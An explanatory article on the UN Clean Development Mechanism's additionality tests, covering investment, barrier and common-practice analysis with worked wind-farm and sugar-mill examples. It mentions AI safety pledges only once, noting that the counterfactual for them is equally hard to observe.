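# The investment, barrier and common-practice tests of the Clean Development Mechanism, and their use on AI safety pledges

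## The Clean Development Mechanism and why projects had to prove additionality

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) was a carbon-trading scheme that the United Nations ran under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries but not those of developing ones. A company that put up a wind farm in India, or burned off the methane from a rubbish tip in Brazil, could register the project with the scheme and earn one credit, formally a certified emission reduction (CER), for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent that the project kept out of the atmosphere. It then sold the credits to buyers in countries with limits to meet. By November 2025 the scheme had 7,830 registered projects, plus 346 programmes that each bundled many smaller ones, and had issued more than 2,457 million credits, according to the UNFCCC's *Report of the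 Conference of the Parties* (2026). (The UNFCCC is the UN's climate convention, whose member governments set the CDM's basic rules.)

Europeans bought most of the credits. From 2005 the European Union required its power stations and factories to hold a permit for every tonne they emitted, and it let them use CDM credits to cover part of what they owed. In 2006 a credit sold for between €5 and €20, while a European utility might have spent €40 to €50 to save the same tonne by switching from coal to gas. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so both sides stood to gain. The European firm saved money, and the developer in India or China had a second income on top of whatever the project earned by selling electricity. That income shrank as the price of a credit fell from about $20 in August 2008 to less than $1 in 2013.

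### What a credit does to world emissions

Even when a project works as intended, its credits only move an emissions cut from one country to another, leaving world emissions unchanged. Suppose a country has agreed to emit no more than 100 million tonnes a year, and its companies buy 10 million credits from wind farms in a country that has no limit. The buyers' country may now emit 110 million tonnes. The effect on world emissions depends on whether the wind farms would have been built without the sale of credits. The table gives the two countries' combined emissions in millions of tonnes.

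| | Without the sale | With the sale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build the farms only because of the credits | 100 + 500 = 600 | 110 + 490 = 600 | 0 |
| Developers would build the farms anyway | 100 + 490 = 590 | 110 + 490 = 600 | +10 |

In the bottom row, the host country emits 490 million tonnes either way, so nothing offsets the extra 10 million tonnes the buyers emit. If the host country had also had a limit, it would have had to give up some of its own allowance with every credit it sold, so it would have been more reluctant to sell credits for cuts that were coming anyway. Developing countries had no limit, so they lost nothing by selling such credits.

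If buyers use N credits against their limits, and a share s of those credits comes from projects that would have gone ahead anyway, world emissions rise by s × N tonnes. Countries had cancelled or retired more than 1,428 million CDM credits in their national registries by November 2025. If a tenth of those came from such projects, the scheme raised world emissions by up to about 143 million tonnes.

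The two rows differ in additionality, the CDM's term for the condition that a project would not have gone ahead without the credits. With the sale, emissions come to 600 million tonnes in both rows, so metering every chimney in both countries would give the same readings whether or not the farms were additional. Only the left-hand column differs. It shows the counterfactual, emissions without the sale, which nobody can observe once the sale has happened. Evidence about additionality therefore has to be indirect. One can examine a developer's finances and circumstances and judge whether a sensible investor would have gone ahead without the credits, or look at what other people did with similar projects and no credits.

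Even so, additionality is easy to judge for some projects. By mid-2013, 38% of all credits had gone to projects that destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from the manufacture of refrigerants, and another 19% to projects that destroyed nitrous oxide. Credits are the only income a factory gets from burning its waste gas, so without them it has little reason to do so unless a law requires it. Wind farms are harder to judge because they also sell electricity, often with a subsidy, and many investors have built them without help from a carbon market.

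AI safety pledges raise the same difficulty. A company that publicly promises a precaution, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release, may have already planned to take it, and nobody outside the company can observe what it would have done without the promise.

### From project file to credit

The developer had to argue that the project was additional in the project design document, which also described the project and estimated the emissions it would avoid. The host country's government then had to approve the project. According to a UN announcement published by Scoop, *Clean Development Mechanism Passes New Milestone*, the government had to attest to the project's potential contribution to sustainable development. That is a separate question from additionality, and a host government had little reason to turn away foreign money on the ground that the project was already going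 ahead.

The project then went to a validator, an accredited auditor formally called a designated operational entity. The Executive Board, the UN body that wrote the CDM's detailed rules, accredited validators, and governments confirmed them at their yearly conference. Most validators on the conference's 2025 list are certification companies, such as AENOR of Spain and the China Classification Society's certification arm. The *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* requires the validator to assess carefully how reliable the developer's data, assumptions and documents are, and to describe its checks in a public report. The Executive Board then registered or rejected the project. Once a registered project was running, an accredited auditor checked the measured emission cuts, and the Board issued the credits.

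The buyer paid the developer for the credits, and the developer paid the validator to check its claims. The scheme took a share of the proceeds to cover its administration, and another 2% of the credits went to the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries protect themselves against climate change. These payments gave nearly everyone involved a reason to want projects approved. Buyers had little reason to be selective, because a credit covered a tonne of European emissions whether or not its project would have gone ahead anyway. The Executive Board was the only reviewer the developer did not hire, and it worked largely from documents that the developer had written and the validator had approved.

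### The steps of the additionality tool

What the Board gave developers and validators to work with was the additionality tool, now numbered TOOL01. Developers did not always have to use it. Someone who proposed a new method for calculating emission cuts could also propose another way of showing additionality. Once an approved method included the tool, though, every project that used the method had to follow it. In version 7, the current one, the steps run in this order:

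- Step 0 (optional): the project is the first of its kind
- Step 1: alternatives to the project, and whether they are legal
- Step 2, investment analysis, or Step 3, barrier analysis
- Step 4: common practice

A developer who can show that the project is the first of its kind can stop at Step 0, because the project then counts as additional. Everyone else goes on to Step 1 and lists the realistic ways of supplying the same output, such as electricity, cement of a given quality or the running of a landfill. The list must include the project itself without CDM registration and, where it applies, carrying on as before. The list also depends on the investor, since a coal-fired power station may be a realistic alternative for a public utility but not for an independent company that builds wind farms. Under the standard method for renewable power on the grid, the developer need only identify one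 credible alternative at this step that would be more attractive than the project.

The developer then removes every alternative that breaks a binding law. If only the project remains, it is not additional, because the law already required it. For example, a company cannot earn credits for capturing landfill gas in a country that requires all landfills to capture it. However, an illegal alternative stays on the list if the developer can show that the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law and that breaches are widespread. This exception is reasonable, since an ignored law has no effect, but it also means that a country could earn more credits by not enforcing its environmental laws.

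Under a footnote in the Clean Development Mechanism's tool, the developer can then do an investment analysis (Step 2), a barrier analysis, or both. The investment analysis is meant to show that the project would not be profitable enough without credits, and the barrier analysis that some obstacle other than low profit stands in the way. The two do not have to agree. A developer whose investment analysis shows a financially attractive project can still argue that it faces a barrier, and the project can proceed if the validator and the Board accept that argument. A project that passes either analysis goes on to Step 4, which checks whether similar projects are already widespread without credits. Under the tool, Step 4 is a "credibility check" on the previous step, but a project that fails it is still rejected.

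### How the tool changed between 2004 and 2012

The first version, the CDM Executive Board's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality*, dates from 22 October 2004. Its middle steps were much the same, including the choice between the investment and barrier tests, but its first and last steps differed. Under Step 0, developers who wanted credits for the period before registration had to show, using documents from the start of the project or earlier, that they had seriously considered CDM income when deciding to go ahead. Under Step 5, developers had to explain how registration and its benefits would overcome the low return or the barrier and so make the project possible. A project that failed Step 5 was not additional.

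The Board removed both steps in version 3, on 16 February 2007. The loss of the date check mattered less, because developers whose projects started before validation still had to follow separate guidance on how to fill in the project file. The loss of Step 5 left a gap in the logic. Suppose a project returns 5% a year without credits and 5.5% with them, when investors want 10%. The project is nearly as unattractive with credits as without them, so if somebody builds it, the reason is probably something else, such as a government that wants the power or a return higher than the file states. The 2004 version required the developer to explain how half a percentage point made the difference. The investment step of version 7 does not require that explanation. The barrier step does, because under it a project is not additional if the CDM does not ease the barriers.

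Step 5 may have given little protection in practice, because a competent consultant could have written the required explanation for almost any project. The developer had only to explain the effect of registration, with no threshold to meet, and could cite benefits such as revenue from credits, lower exchange-rate risk or new investors who would accept a smaller return.

Later revisions mostly added detail. In May 2008 the Board clarified how to choose the benchmark, the rate of return below which a project counts as unattractive, and in July 2008 it attached guidance on the investment analysis. In November 2011 it introduced guidelines on common practice and on projects that are the first of their kind. In 2004, being first had been one example of a barrier, and a developer who relied on it still had to pass the remaining steps. By version 7, which took effect on 23 November 2012, being first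 was enough to show additionality.

The UNFCCC's page for the *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) still listed version 7 as active in February 2026. There will be no version 8 under the CDM because governments ended all revisions to the mechanism's methods and tools in November 2025.

### The closing of the CDM

The CDM no longer registers projects or issues credits for emission cuts made after 31 December 2020 (UNFCCC, 2022). It was still issuing credits for earlier cuts when governments met in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 and chose the earliest closing date on offer. Developers had until 30 June 2026 to request their last credits, and all transactions in the CDM's own registry stop on 31 December 2026. According to the UNFCCC, the registry's administrator will cancel any credits still pending on 1 July 2027 if nobody has paid the administrative charge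 for them. The pending account held more than 423 million credits in November 2025. The UN must then keep the project documents for at least fifteen years, so researchers will still be able to read what developers claimed.

The CDM's successor is the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism. CDM projects can move to it if their host government approves, but few governments had given approval by mid-November 2025. At that point, Johnstone and Kuci (2025), in *Article 6 in Focus*, counted approvals for 359 of the 2,462 projects and programmes that had applied. The approval deadline then moved to 30 June 2026. Developers of approved projects that keep their CDM calculation method have until 31 December 2026 to file an addendum to the project file, according to the UNFCCC's *Transition of CDM activities* page.

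The new scheme approved its first credits in early 2026, for a clean-cooking project that had moved over from the CDM. Dodds (2026), in *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement*, reports that the project received roughly 40% fewer credits than it would have under the old rules, because the new scheme used updated data and more cautious calculations. That reduction reflects how many tonnes the project saves, not whether it needed the credits. The UNFCCC's *Draft annual report of the Supervisory Body*, written for a meeting in July 2026, records that the Supervisory Body, the new scheme's counterpart to the Executive Board, revised the scheme's own additionality standard in May. By the time of the draft, the Supervisory Body had accredited 17 validators, processed four requests for credits and completed one of them.

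## How the investment test works

In the investment analysis, Step 2 of the Clean Development Mechanism's additionality tool, the developer tries to show that the project would be a poor investment without income from credits. The tool offers three methods. Simple cost analysis is for projects with no income besides credits. Developers of other projects choose between investment comparison analysis, which compares the project with its alternatives, and benchmark analysis, which compares its return with the return investors normally want.

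The tool covers all this in about three pages. Most of the detail is in a companion document, UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* (TOOL27). The Executive Board first adopted it in 2008, after finding problems with developers' financial claims in its project reviews. Version 14 took effect on 31 May 2024, according to the version list in *Investment analysis* (2024).

### Simple cost analysis

For an HFC-23 project, whose only income is from credits, the factory's owner documents the costs of the project and of each alternative, and shows that at least one alternative is cheaper. Letting the gas escape costs nothing, so the project passes with no need to calculate a rate of return.

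A developer can use this method only if the alternatives earn nothing either. A landfill operator who flares methane gets no income from it, but could have burned the gas in a generator and sold the electricity, which might have paid for itself without credits. Under the 2004 version of the Clean Development Mechanism's tool, only the project's own income counted, so a flare qualified for this method whatever else the operator could have done with the gas.

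### Investment comparison analysis

The developer picks a financial measure, calculates it for the project and for the alternatives left over from Step 1, and compares the results. The measure can be the internal rate of return (IRR), a cost-benefit ratio, a unit cost such as dollars per kilowatt-hour, or the net present value, which is today's value of all future net income minus the cost of the project. The project passes if any alternative scores better, because the project is then not the most attractive option. The developer must use the same assumptions throughout unless there is a good reason for a difference, so it cannot simply assume expensive fuel for the project and cheap fuel for the alternatives.

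Comparing a project with its alternatives is a sensible test when the investor can choose only one. A factory that needs one new boiler will buy either a coal boiler or a biomass boiler, and if coal is cheaper, the biomass boiler probably needs help. The test is much weaker when the investor could do both. If a wind farm returns 12% and a gas plant returns 14%, a company with enough capital may well build both, yet the wind farm passes the test because its return is lower.

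The choice of measure can also change the result. A project that costs 1 million and returns 20% ranks above one that costs 50 million and returns 12% if the developer compares them by IRR. But the larger project makes far more money, so it ranks higher by net present value at any ordinary discount rate. The tool lets the developer choose the "most suitable" measure.

The CDM's successor, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, gives developers less choice of method. Its UNFCCC tool, also called *Investment analysis*, took effect on 30 October 2025. It allows the benchmark method only if the developer's sole alternative is to carry on as before without investing in anything. If any alternative involves an investment, the developer must use the comparison method.

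### Benchmark analysis and the internal rate of return

Benchmark analysis needs two numbers, the project's return and the return that investors normally require. The project's return is its IRR, the discount rate at which its future net income is worth exactly what it costs. If a project costs C, earns Rₜ in year t, spends Oₜ on running costs that year and lasts n years, the IRR is the value of r that solves

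C = (R₁ − O₁)/(1 + r) + (R₂ − O₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (Rₙ − Oₙ)/(1 + r)ⁿ

Take an invented wind farm. It costs 100 million to build, earns 11.6 million a year from selling electricity, spends 2.5 million a year on running costs and lasts 20 years, after which it is worth nothing. Prices stay constant and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the farm pays no tax. Its net income is 9.1 million a year, so the equation becomes

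100 = 9.1/(1 + r) + 9.1/(1 + r)² + … + 9.1/(1 + r)²⁰

A spreadsheet finds r by testing values until the two sides match, since there is no simple formula for it. At 6.5%, the first year's 9.1 million is worth 8.5 million today and the twentieth year's is worth 2.6 million. The twenty present values add up to about 100 million, so the farm's IRR is about 6.5%.

Developers want this figure to be low, and several rules in TOOL27 limit how they can push it down. They must either cover the project's whole working life or cover at least ten years and add the fair value of the assets at the end. If the developer counted only the first ten years and gave the turbines no value at the end, the farm would take in 91 million on an outlay of 100 million and would appear to lose money. The inputs must be those that applied when the developer decided to invest, so a later fall in the price of electricity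 cannot be used to lower the figure. Developers must also leave out money spent before the decision, because it is gone whether or not the project proceeds.

There are also two kinds of IRR. The project IRR ignores how the developer raises the money, so it leaves out interest and loan repayments. The equity IRR is the return to the owners, so it counts only the money they put in themselves and treats loan payments as a cost. Suppose the owners of the wind farm borrow half the 100 million at 5% and repay it in equal instalments over 20 years. They then put in 50 million and keep about 5.1 million a year, which gives an equity IRR of about 8.0%, while the project IRR is still 6.5%.

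Owners bear more risk than lenders and want a higher return, so the equity IRR and the project IRR need different benchmarks. TOOL27 compares the equity IRR with the return that shareholders require, and the project IRR with either the average cost of all the money in the project or a commercial lending rate. If shareholders require about 11% and the average cost of money is 8%, a developer who compared the 6.5% project IRR with the shareholders' 11% would report a shortfall of 4.5 percentage points instead of 1.5.

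### Where the benchmark comes from

The 2004 tool named three sources for a benchmark, and version 7 has five:

- government bond rates plus a premium for risk, which an independent expert or official financial data must support
- the cost of finance and the returns that bankers and private equity funds require on comparable projects
- the company's own cost of capital, if no other company could carry out the project
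- a rate that the government has approved for investment decisions
- any other indicator, if the developer can show that none of the above applies and can justify the choice

The benchmark should generally reflect the market, not one developer's profit expectations or attitude to risk. If several companies could build a wind farm on a site, one company's refusal to build it for less than a 15% return proves little, because another might accept 9%. A company's own rate makes sense when nobody else could do the project, as when a factory owner upgrades equipment already on site. In that case, TOOL27 requires evidence that the company's board or shareholders adopted the rate, and the validator must check at least three years of accounts to see how the company treated similar projects.

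For a project IRR the usual market benchmark is the weighted average cost of capital (WACC), the average rate that a project must pay on the money it uses:

WACC = rₑ × Wₑ + r_d × W_d × (1 − T)

Here rₑ is the cost of equity, the return shareholders require, and r_d is the interest rate on debt. Wₑ and W_d are the shares of the funding that come from shareholders and lenders, and T is the corporate tax rate. The formula includes tax because companies can usually deduct interest from taxable profit, which makes debt cheaper. The developer should use the mix of debt and equity typical of the industry in that country, or half of each if those figures aren't available.

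Interest rates are easy to look up, but shareholders do not publish the return they require. A developer can estimate it with the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula in finance:

rₑ = r_f + β × (r_m − r_f)

The risk-free rate r_f is the yield on long-term government bonds, r_m is the expected return of the stock market, and β measures how strongly shares in the project's industry move with the market. If bonds pay 4%, the market is expected to return 10% and β is 1.2, the cost of equity is 4 + 1.2 × 6 = 11.2%. This calculation needs good local data, so TOOL27 allows it only in a country with a reasonably active stock exchange more than ten years old, long-dated government bonds in its own currency, and at least three listed companies in the project's industry. Version 12, from November 2022, lists just 14 countries that meet the conditions on the exchange and the bonds, including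 China, India and Brazil.

Developers in any country, including those 14, can use the default costs of equity in the appendix to TOOL27, which the Board introduced in June 2011. In version 12, each default is the sum of a risk-free rate of 3.9%, a premium of 2.8% for holding shares instead of bonds, and a premium for the risk of investing in that country. The Board then adds one percentage point for industries such as chemicals, mining and transport, and subtracts half a point for farming and forestry. Energy projects need no adjustment, and their defaults range from 6.70% in Singapore to 27.10% in countries such as Venezuela and Yemen. The default is 7.69% in China, 9.77% in India, 10.91% in Brazil and 14.39% in Kenya. These are real rates, so if the project's cash flows include inflation, the developer has to add forecast inflation to the default.

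The defaults can change considerably in a few years. Gold Standard, a foundation that certifies carbon credits, gives the history for Turkey in its *Appendix to Investment Analysis Tool 27* (2025). Under the CDM's method, Turkey's default for energy projects fell from 13.63% in 2011 to 11.06% in 2016, then rose to 16.56% in 2023. Most of the rise came from the country premium, which nearly tripled. Investors want higher returns when a country becomes riskier, so a higher benchmark is defensible, but it also makes the test easier to pass for a project with the same return.

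If the invented wind farm raises half its money from shareholders at Brazil's default return of 10.91% and borrows the other half at 5%, its benchmark is a WACC of 0.5 × 10.91 + 0.5 × 5, or about 8%. The farm returns 6.5%, 1.5 percentage points below the benchmark. At a discount rate of 8%, its future net income is worth 89.3 million, which is 10.7 million less than the farm costs.

### Why credit income stays out of the calculation

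Suppose the farm's credits are worth 1.1 million a year. They raise its net income to 10.2 million and its IRR to about 8.0%, just enough to meet the benchmark. The higher IRR matters to the developer, who expects to receive the credits. But additionality has to be judged without credit income, because the question is what the developer would have done without the credits. If developers included that income, a farm that was profitable without credits and a farm that needed them would both look attractive, and the validator could not tell them apart.

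The calculation can include subsidies and development aid, since the developer would normally receive them with or without the CDM. But some subsidies shrink when the company sells credits. In an example from the successor scheme's tool, a clean technology costs $100 per unit of output, a dirty one costs $60, and the government has promised to pay whatever gap remains. The government pays $40 without credits, but $30 if the company sells credits worth $10. The credits save the government money but don't change what the company builds. When public funding is larger than the expected credit income, a developer under the successor scheme must therefore show that the public money would not have filled the gap by itself.

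Under the CDM's tool, by contrast, the developer has to show only that the project's expected return is below the benchmark without credits, not that credits would make up the shortfall. UNFCCC's *Default values for the expected return on equity* states that a project whose expected return is below the benchmark "may be considered additional". The table applies this rule to the invented wind farm, using TOOL27's version 12 defaults and, unrealistically, the same loan terms in every country.

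| Country | Default cost of equity | Benchmark (WACC) | Return without credits, 6.5% | Return with credits, 8.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.69% | 6.3% | Meets it | Meets it |
| India | 9.77% | 7.4% | Falls short | Meets it |
| Brazil | 10.91% | 8.0% | Falls short | Meets it |
| Kenya | 14.39% | 9.7% | Falls short | Falls short |

In China the farm fails the investment test because it is attractive without credits. In India and Brazil it passes, and the credits plausibly make it attractive. It also passes in Kenya, although it stays 1.7 points below the benchmark even with credits. It passes there because nothing in the investment analysis replaced Step 5 of the 2004 tool, which required developers to explain how the credits would enable the project. The successor scheme has restored that requirement in a stricter form, and developers must now give credible evidence.

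The Chinese result also depends on how the UNFCCC calculates its defaults. For 2022, the year of version 12, the successor's tool gives China a cost of equity of 9.20% instead of 7.69%. That would raise the benchmark to 7.1%, so the same farm would pass.

### Sensitivity analysis

Because the test relies on forecasts, the developer must also check whether its conclusion holds if the forecasts are somewhat wrong. Under TOOL27, the developer varies every input that makes up more than 20% of total costs or total revenues, generally by at least 10% in each direction. The validator can add smaller inputs that matter to the result. For the wind farm, the developer varies revenue, construction cost and running costs. Running costs qualify because they total 50 million over 20 years, a third of the farm's spending. Only changes that improve the return can weaken the developer's case.

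| Change | IRR without credits |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Running costs 10% lower | 6.9% |
| Construction cost 10% lower | 7.9% |
| Revenue 10% higher | 8.1% |
| Construction and running costs both 10% lower | 8.3% |

A 10% cut in construction cost leaves the farm's return just below the 8% benchmark, but a 10% rise in revenue lifts it above. Under the CDM's tool, this does not rule the project out. The validator has to judge how likely the rise in revenue is, taking into account past trends, government policy and whether several inputs tend to move together. The developer therefore argues that a 10% rise is unrealistic. It might show a 20-year contract that fixes the price of electricity, so that only stronger winds could raise revenue, and wind measurements showing that the output forecast is already a fair average. Without a fixed price the argument is harder to make, and developers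 and the Board came to disagree about which power tariffs a developer could use.

The successor's tool does not allow this argument. A project is not additional if any of the required variations brings its return up to the benchmark, so the hypothetical wind farm would fail on the revenue variation alone.

The stricter rule rejects farms that credits could make attractive. At 1.1 million a year, the farm's credits raise its return as much as a 9.5% rise in electricity revenue would. A developer who shows that the farm is unattractive even with 10% more revenue has therefore more or less shown that credits of this size would not make it attractive either. If credits could bring a farm up to the benchmark, a 10% error in the revenue forecast could too, so the farm fails the stricter rule. It can pass the CDM's rule, but only if the validator is confident about revenue to within a few percent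 over 20 years, and few forecasts of power prices or wind are that accurate.

This difficulty shrinks as credits become a larger part of a project's income, and it disappears for HFC-23 projects. If the farm's credits were worth 5 million a year, they would raise its return to about 12.8%, far higher than a 10% change in revenue could.

### The case for the test

The main argument for the test is that it follows the way investors decide. A company or bank considering a wind farm estimates the costs and income, works out the return, and turns the project down if the return is too low. Step 2 gives the validator the same calculation. The UNFCCC explains many of the rules in TOOL27 in these terms. The aim is to find out whether a reasonable investor would have gone ahead without the CDM, so the inputs must have been available on the day of the decision, and the benchmark must be one a typical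 investor would use.

A reader can also redo the calculation. The project file must include enough of the assumptions for someone else to get the same result, and the developer must give the UNFCCC a spreadsheet with readable formulas and unlocked cells. The public gets at least a read-only copy, though the developer can black out parts of it for a good reason. Anyone who thinks the electricity price is too low can enter a higher one and see how much the return changes, as with the invented farm. This is an advantage over a claim based on a consultant's judgment, because a critic can say which number is wrong and how much it matters.

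Redoing the calculation catches arithmetic mistakes and shows which inputs drive the result, but it cannot show whether the developer, who chooses the inputs, believed them. A company could give its bank one forecast and its validator another, and the arithmetic in both would be correct. The successor's tool therefore requires the data to match what the company showed its own managers and its investors or lenders. TOOL27 similarly requires a company's internal benchmark to be supported by evidence of a decision by its board or shareholders.

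The argument from investor behaviour also holds only for investors who decide based on returns. The tool used by the CDM's successor excludes cases such as a city building a metro, because public authorities often build things that lose money. The CDM's tool still applies the test to public investors, but lets them include non-market costs and benefits if the host country normally chooses its public investments that way. A state-owned utility ordered to meet a wind-power target could report a return of 6.5%, fall short of an 8% benchmark and pass Step 2, even though it would have built the farm anyway.

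## How the barrier and common-practice tests work

The barrier analysis, Step 3 of the additionality tool, is for projects that look profitable on paper but still do not go ahead. For example, a sugar mill might expect a good return from burning its cane waste in a modern boiler and selling the spare electricity, but find that nobody in the region can maintain the boiler and no bank will lend for one.

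### Which obstacles count as barriers

The Clean Development Mechanism's tool divides barriers into investment barriers, technological barriers and others. An investment barrier is a difficulty in raising money, as opposed to a low return. The tool gives two examples:

- private companies have built similar projects only with grants or other finance on non-commercial terms
- no private capital is available, at home or abroad, because investors see the country as too risky, as shown by its credit rating or a reputable report on investing there

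It gives four examples of technological barriers:

- the region lacks trained people to run and maintain the equipment, so it is likely to break down or underperform
- the region lacks infrastructure, as when a factory cannot switch to natural gas because no pipeline reaches it
- the technology is much more likely to fail under local conditions than its alternatives, according to scientific literature or the manufacturer
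- nobody supplies the technology in the region

The tool has no examples of other barriers. Developers should preferably take these from the approved method for their type of project. One such list is in the method for blended cement, in which materials such as coal ash replace part of the most polluting ingredient. The Board revised this method in October 2009, according to UNFCCC's *Executive Board of the Clean Development Mechanism Fiftieth Meeting Report* (2009). Developers can argue that customers will not accept the product, and the method specifies the documents they need. The revision deleted technological barriers because blended-cement projects are unlikely to face any.

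### What the developer must show

Nearly every investment runs into difficulties, so an obstacle counts only if it would stop the project from going ahead without the credits. If the sugar mill would buy the modern boiler anyway, after a year of trouble finding mechanics, that trouble is not a barrier. The obstacle must also leave open at least one of the alternatives from Step 1, which for the mill might be buying the modern boiler without credits, buying a new boiler of the old type, or keeping the boiler it has.

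| Claimed obstacle | Modern boiler | New boiler of the old type | Present boiler | Can it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technicians for modern boilers | Blocked | Open | Open | Yes |
| No bank will lend to the mill | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Yes |
| Modern boilers need more maintenance | Open, but less convenient | Open | Open | No |
| Drought leaves too little cane waste for any boiler | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | No |

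A drought that affects all of a mill's options equally does not count as a barrier to the project. The mill will do something, so if a barrier rules out every option on the developer's list, the list is missing the one the mill will take. When a barrier affects several alternatives, the developer has to explain why it affects the project most.

The CDM must also relieve the obstacle. This is harder than it looks because the CDM mainly provides money, and the money comes late. The mill has to buy its boiler before it earns any credits, so credits can help with the purchase only if their buyer pays in advance or a bank treats the expected income as a reason to lend. For small projects, UNFCCC's *Non-binding best practice examples to demonstrate additionality for SSC project activities* suggests a statement from the bank that credit revenue was critical to its approval of the loan. The statement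 is useful evidence because the bank decided whether to lend. But a bank loses nothing by signing one for a client whose loan it would have approved anyway.

Anecdotes alone are not enough to prove a barrier. The developer must supply at least one more solid document, such as a law, an industry survey, official statistics, market prices or the written opinion of an independent expert, and must interpret it conservatively. All of these come from outside the company. For projects whose alternatives exclude one another, as the mill's boilers do, the Board has a second tool, UNFCCC's *Combined tool to identify the baseline scenario and demonstrate additionality*. It also accepts the company's own papers, including board minutes, correspondence and budgets.

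A survey can show that mills in the region struggle to find technicians, but not whether this mill would have bought the boiler anyway. Board minutes can show what the directors thought, but directors who expect to apply for credits can write them with the validator in mind. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a 2016 study for the European Commission, Cames, Harthan and colleagues regard the gap between what developers and regulators know as inherent in crediting schemes.

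The combined tool also directs the validator to consider the industry. For example, a shortage of engineers is a bigger obstacle in an industry of small firms than in one of multinationals, which can bring in engineers from elsewhere.

### The 2009 guidelines

A developer with a very profitable project could rely on the barrier step without presenting the project's finances. The Board asked its Methodologies Panel, a committee of technical experts, how to handle such cases. The panel replied in 2008 with the UNFCCC's *Proposal for an enhanced barrier test for project activities*. It reasoned that high profits might be enough to overcome the claimed barrier. For example, if the claimed barrier is a lack of trained mechanics, a mill that expects to earn 25% a year on a boiler can afford to train one.

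The panel suggested starting with new factories that use waste, waste gas or waste heat as a fuel or raw material. If their developers wanted to use only the barrier test, they would have to show one of the following:

- the project was the first of its kind in the country or region
- the CDM would relieve at least one barrier that the project's own profits could not
- lenders or investors had provided the money only after taking the CDM into account, according to credible independent evidence

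The public sent 26 comments by the deadline of 3 September 2008, according to the UNFCCC. In October 2009 the Board approved a more general rule in the *Guidelines for objective demonstration and assessment of barriers*. Under this rule, an obstacle that money can remove does not count as a barrier in Step 3. The developer has to estimate the cost of removing it and include that in the investment analysis.

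Suppose nobody in the area can maintain the turbines of the invented wind farm, and training and keeping a team would cost 0.3 million a year. This would reduce the farm's net income from 9.1 million to 8.8 million and its IRR from 6.5% to 6.1%. In China, where the benchmark is 6.3%, the extra cost is enough for the farm to pass the investment test. A developer can therefore still use a genuine problem to pass, but a shortage of technicians would give little help to a project with a 20% return. Developers can account for some risks in the same way, by including insurance premiums in the investment analysis.

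The guidelines leave little room for the barrier test. An obstacle that money can remove belongs in the investment analysis. Credits usually cannot remove other obstacles either, and a project fails the test if the CDM does not relieve its barrier. The test is therefore left with obstacles that credits can remove and ordinary income cannot. For example, a European buyer might pay for credits in euros, which could reassure a foreign lender who distrusts the local currency. Most of the tool's own examples are harder to fit. Training staff is a cost, so it belongs in the investment analysis, and a single factory's credits are unlikely to bring it a gas pipeline.

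There is still a case for a separate barrier test, because companies sometimes ignore investments that would pay for themselves. According to the CDM's method for making vehicle fleets more efficient, fleet owners are often sceptical of fuel-saving technology and reluctant to adopt it. Such a project would fail an investment test because it is financially attractive, even if the prospect of credits persuaded the owner to act. But a sceptical owner and an owner who was about to invest anyway can submit the same project file. In August 2026, the UNFCCC's *Guidelines* page still listed the first version of the 2009 rules as current.

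### Common practice as a matter of judgment

The common-practice test, Step 4, checks whether a claimed barrier has also stopped others. If a lack of technicians keeps mills from installing modern boilers, the country should have few modern boilers outside the CDM. Low returns should have the same effect, so the test applies to projects that passed either the investment or the barrier analysis.

Until November 2011, every developer who used the tool did the common-practice check by written argument. Since then, most projects have used a numerical test, which covers four types of measure: switching fuels or raw materials, switching technology (including to renewable energy), destroying methane, and preventing methane from forming. Projects outside those types, such as industrial gas, transport and forestry projects, still use written argument.

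The developer looks for projects of similar scale, under comparable regulations and in the same area, normally the whole country. It leaves out other CDM projects, including those that have only published a project file for public comment. If it finds similar projects, it must identify an "essential distinction" between them and its own. The others may have received a subsidy that it cannot get, or may not have faced a barrier that it does. A change in conditions since the others went ahead also counts if it is fundamental and verifiable. Without an essential distinction, the project is common practice and therefore not additional.

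Suppose twelve mills already have modern boilers, and all twelve received a government grant that ended in 2008. A mill that applies in 2010 has a good argument that its project is different, because anyone can check when the grant ended, and the twelve boilers show only what mills did with a grant. But no two projects are identical, so another developer could argue that the existing mills are larger, closer to a port or owned by richer companies. The tool does not specify how large a difference must be, or how many similar projects are too many, so the result depends heavily on the validator's judgment.

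### Common practice as a count

The numerical test is now in a separate tool, TOOL24, whose current version is UNFCCC's *Common practice* (2015). It works as follows:

1. The developer calculates a range from 50% below the project's capacity to 50% above it.
2. It counts the plants in the host country that fall within this range and supply the same output, leaving out CDM projects. This number is N_all.
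3. It counts how many of those plants use a different technology from the project. This number is N_diff.
4. It calculates F = 1 − N_diff/N_all.

F is the share of comparable plants that use the project's technology. The project is common practice if F is above 0.2 and the number of plants using its technology, N_all − N_diff, is greater than 3.

For a 30-megawatt project, the developer counts plants between 15 and 45 megawatts. Suppose the country has 40 such plants outside the CDM, and 30 of them use a different technology. F is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25, and the other ten plants use the same technology as the project. Both figures exceed their limits, so the project fails, however low its expected return. The table varies the numbers to show the effect of each limit.

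| Comparable plants | Different technology | Same technology | F | Common practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.20 | No, F is not above 0.2 |
| 12 | 9 | 3 | 0.25 | No, only three similar plants |
| 200 | 170 | 30 | 0.15 | No, F is not above 0.2 |

The minimum number protects projects in small countries, where one or two plants can be a large share of the total, and the minimum share protects projects in large countries, where even a rare technology may have dozens of plants.

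Anyone with a list of plants can redo this arithmetic, but the result depends on which plants count as using a different technology. Developers can now make their arguments about essential distinctions when deciding which plants to include in N_diff. For common practice, the combined tool defines a different technology broadly. Two plants can qualify as different if they vary in fuel, raw material or size class, or if the cost of what they produce differs by at least 20%. They can also qualify if the investment climate, including subsidies, government policies and access to technology, was different when their owners decided to build. Two wind farms with identical turbines can therefore count as different technologies because one received a subsidy. In the example of 40 plants, the developer needs to reclassify only two of the ten similar plants to bring F down to 0.20 and pass.

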